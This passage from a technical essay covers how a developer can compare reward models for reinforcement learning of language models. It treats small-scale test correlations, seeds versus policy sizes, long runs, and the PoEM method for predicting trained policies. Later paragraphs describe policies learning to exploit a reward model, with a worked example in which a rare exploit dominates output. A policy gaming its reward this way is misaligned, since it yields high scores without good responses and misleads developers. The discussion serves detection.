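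Running only the top candidates at realistic scale makes r hard to measure. The cheap scores of the top 4 out of 16 have about half the spread of the full group's, which shrinks a correlation of 0.8 to about 0.56. The developer should therefore include at least one candidate that the cheap test rejected.

At r = 0.5, replacing the fourth-ranked candidate with a random lower-ranked one reduces the combined plan's expected gain only slightly, from 1.53 to about 1.48. If r is actually −0.3, the replacement raises the gain from 0.63 to about 0.76.

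The rejected candidate should beat all three favourites about 3% of the time if r is 0.8, 25% if r is zero, and 40% if r is −0.3. A single such win is therefore strong evidence against the small-scale test, though it could still be luck.

The next decision is whether to repeat runs with new seeds or to vary the policy's size. Suppose a comparison of two reward models has two random errors, one from the seed and one from the policy's size, each with a variance of 1. Three seeds at one size leave a variance of 1 + 1/3 = 1.33, because repeating runs at the same size doesn't reduce the error from size. One seed at each of three sizes leaves a variance of 2/3. If size turns out not to matter, three sizes reduce the seed error as much as three seeds at one size would, so little is lost. The smaller sizes also take less compute.

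If one reward model's lead grows or shrinks steadily with policy size, the developer should look at the trend and give most weight to the largest policy instead of averaging over sizes. When the leaders are close, some runs still need to be repeated to tell a trend from noise. For choosing a winner, however, testing new candidates tends to help more than adding seeds. With the noisiest realistic runs in the table above, running the top four candidates once each gains 1.22, while running the top two twice each gains about 1.16.

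At least one realistic run should continue well past the point where the developer expects quality to peak, because shorter runs can't locate the peak or show what follows it. One long run can also replace several short ones. DataDecide found that partly trained models ranked datasets as well as fully trained models that had used the same compute. If this holds for policies, a developer can save a checkpoint every few hundred steps, grade them all, and learn what the result would have been if training had stopped at any of them.

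A developer with 16 reward models and money for about five realistic runs could test the two favourites and one rejected candidate at the intended size, and test the favourites again at a quarter of that size. One of the full-sized runs would continue for two or three times the planned length. All five runs should use the planned algorithm.

### Predicting a run from policies already trained

Realistic runs leave behind trained policies, which may help to predict the effect of a reward model that no policy has trained against. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, propose a way to do this without further reinforcement learning. It relies on a known result about training with a KL penalty of weight β. The ideal policy for a reward r is

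$$\pi_r(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the starting policy. Taking logarithms shows that the change in a response's log-probability equals its reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, the changes in log-probability add up with the same weights.

Suppose the new reward is 0.7 times reward 1 plus 0.3 times reward 2. Training on reward 1 raised a response's log-probability by 2, and training on reward 2 lowered it by 1. The predicted change is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1, so the response becomes about three times as likely, before rescaling the probabilities to sum to one.

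A new reward model is rarely an exact sum of old ones. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore use it to score a small set of responses, then regress those scores on the old policies' changes in log-probability to find the weights. About 100 prompts with four responses each were enough in their tests. They then generate text by combining the old policies' predictions at every token.

They measure success by the share of the reward gain from real training that the prediction recovers. For combinations of simple programmed rewards, such as vocabulary diversity or readability, the typical error was 28% of the gain for policies trained with GRPO and 19% for policies trained with DPO. Repeating the real training with another seed gave errors of 12% and 17%. For combinations of learned reward models trained with PPO, the typical errors were 5% and 7%, though there were 11 such combinations.

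The most relevant test used five policies trained against smaller reward models to predict the result of training against an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same family. The prediction matched the real reward gain and was closer to the trained policy than a second training run was. This was a fairly easy case, since each of the five policies already achieved most of the gain. The prediction recovered less of the gain when it was based on nine policies trained against other groups' reward models.

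The regression can also help identify predictions that are likely to fail. Hamidieh and colleagues compute a coverage score, the share of variation in the new reward that the old policies explain on held-out prompts. They counted a prediction as failed if it recovered less than half of the gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the starting policy was. Three of the 23 predictions with good coverage failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with poor coverage. The right coverage threshold varied between groups of policies, so a developer can't simply copy it.

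The main weakness of these tests for comparing reward models is that they measure the new reward model's score, not the quality of the responses. A prediction could match the score perfectly while the real policy learned to exploit the reward model. To detect this, the developer would have to generate responses from the predicted policy and have trusted judges grade them. Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested whether their method predicts such side effects, and they warn that it can miss rare exploits even with good coverage.

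The formula for the ideal policy shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the starting policy writes an exploit once in 10,000 responses, and the reward model scores it 10β above everything else. The formula multiplies the exploit's probability by e¹⁰ (about 22,000) relative to other responses, so the exploit makes up 69% of the ideal policy's output. A calibration set of 400 responses from the starting policy would have about a 4% chance of containing the exploit.

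The tests were also limited in scale. Most trained a 0.6-billion-parameter policy, updated only a small set of added weights, and ran for 28 to 232 steps when training was online. Hamidieh and colleagues have not explored larger models or longer training. The theory also assumes a KL penalty measured from a fixed starting policy, whereas DeepSeek used a very small penalty for R1 and repeatedly replaced the reference policy.

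The method can't use a ranking of small policies to predict the ranking of large ones, because all the old policies must come from the same starting model as the new one. A frontier developer would first need several full-sized runs with different rewards. It could then test the method without any new training by setting one policy aside, predicting it from the others, and having people grade both.
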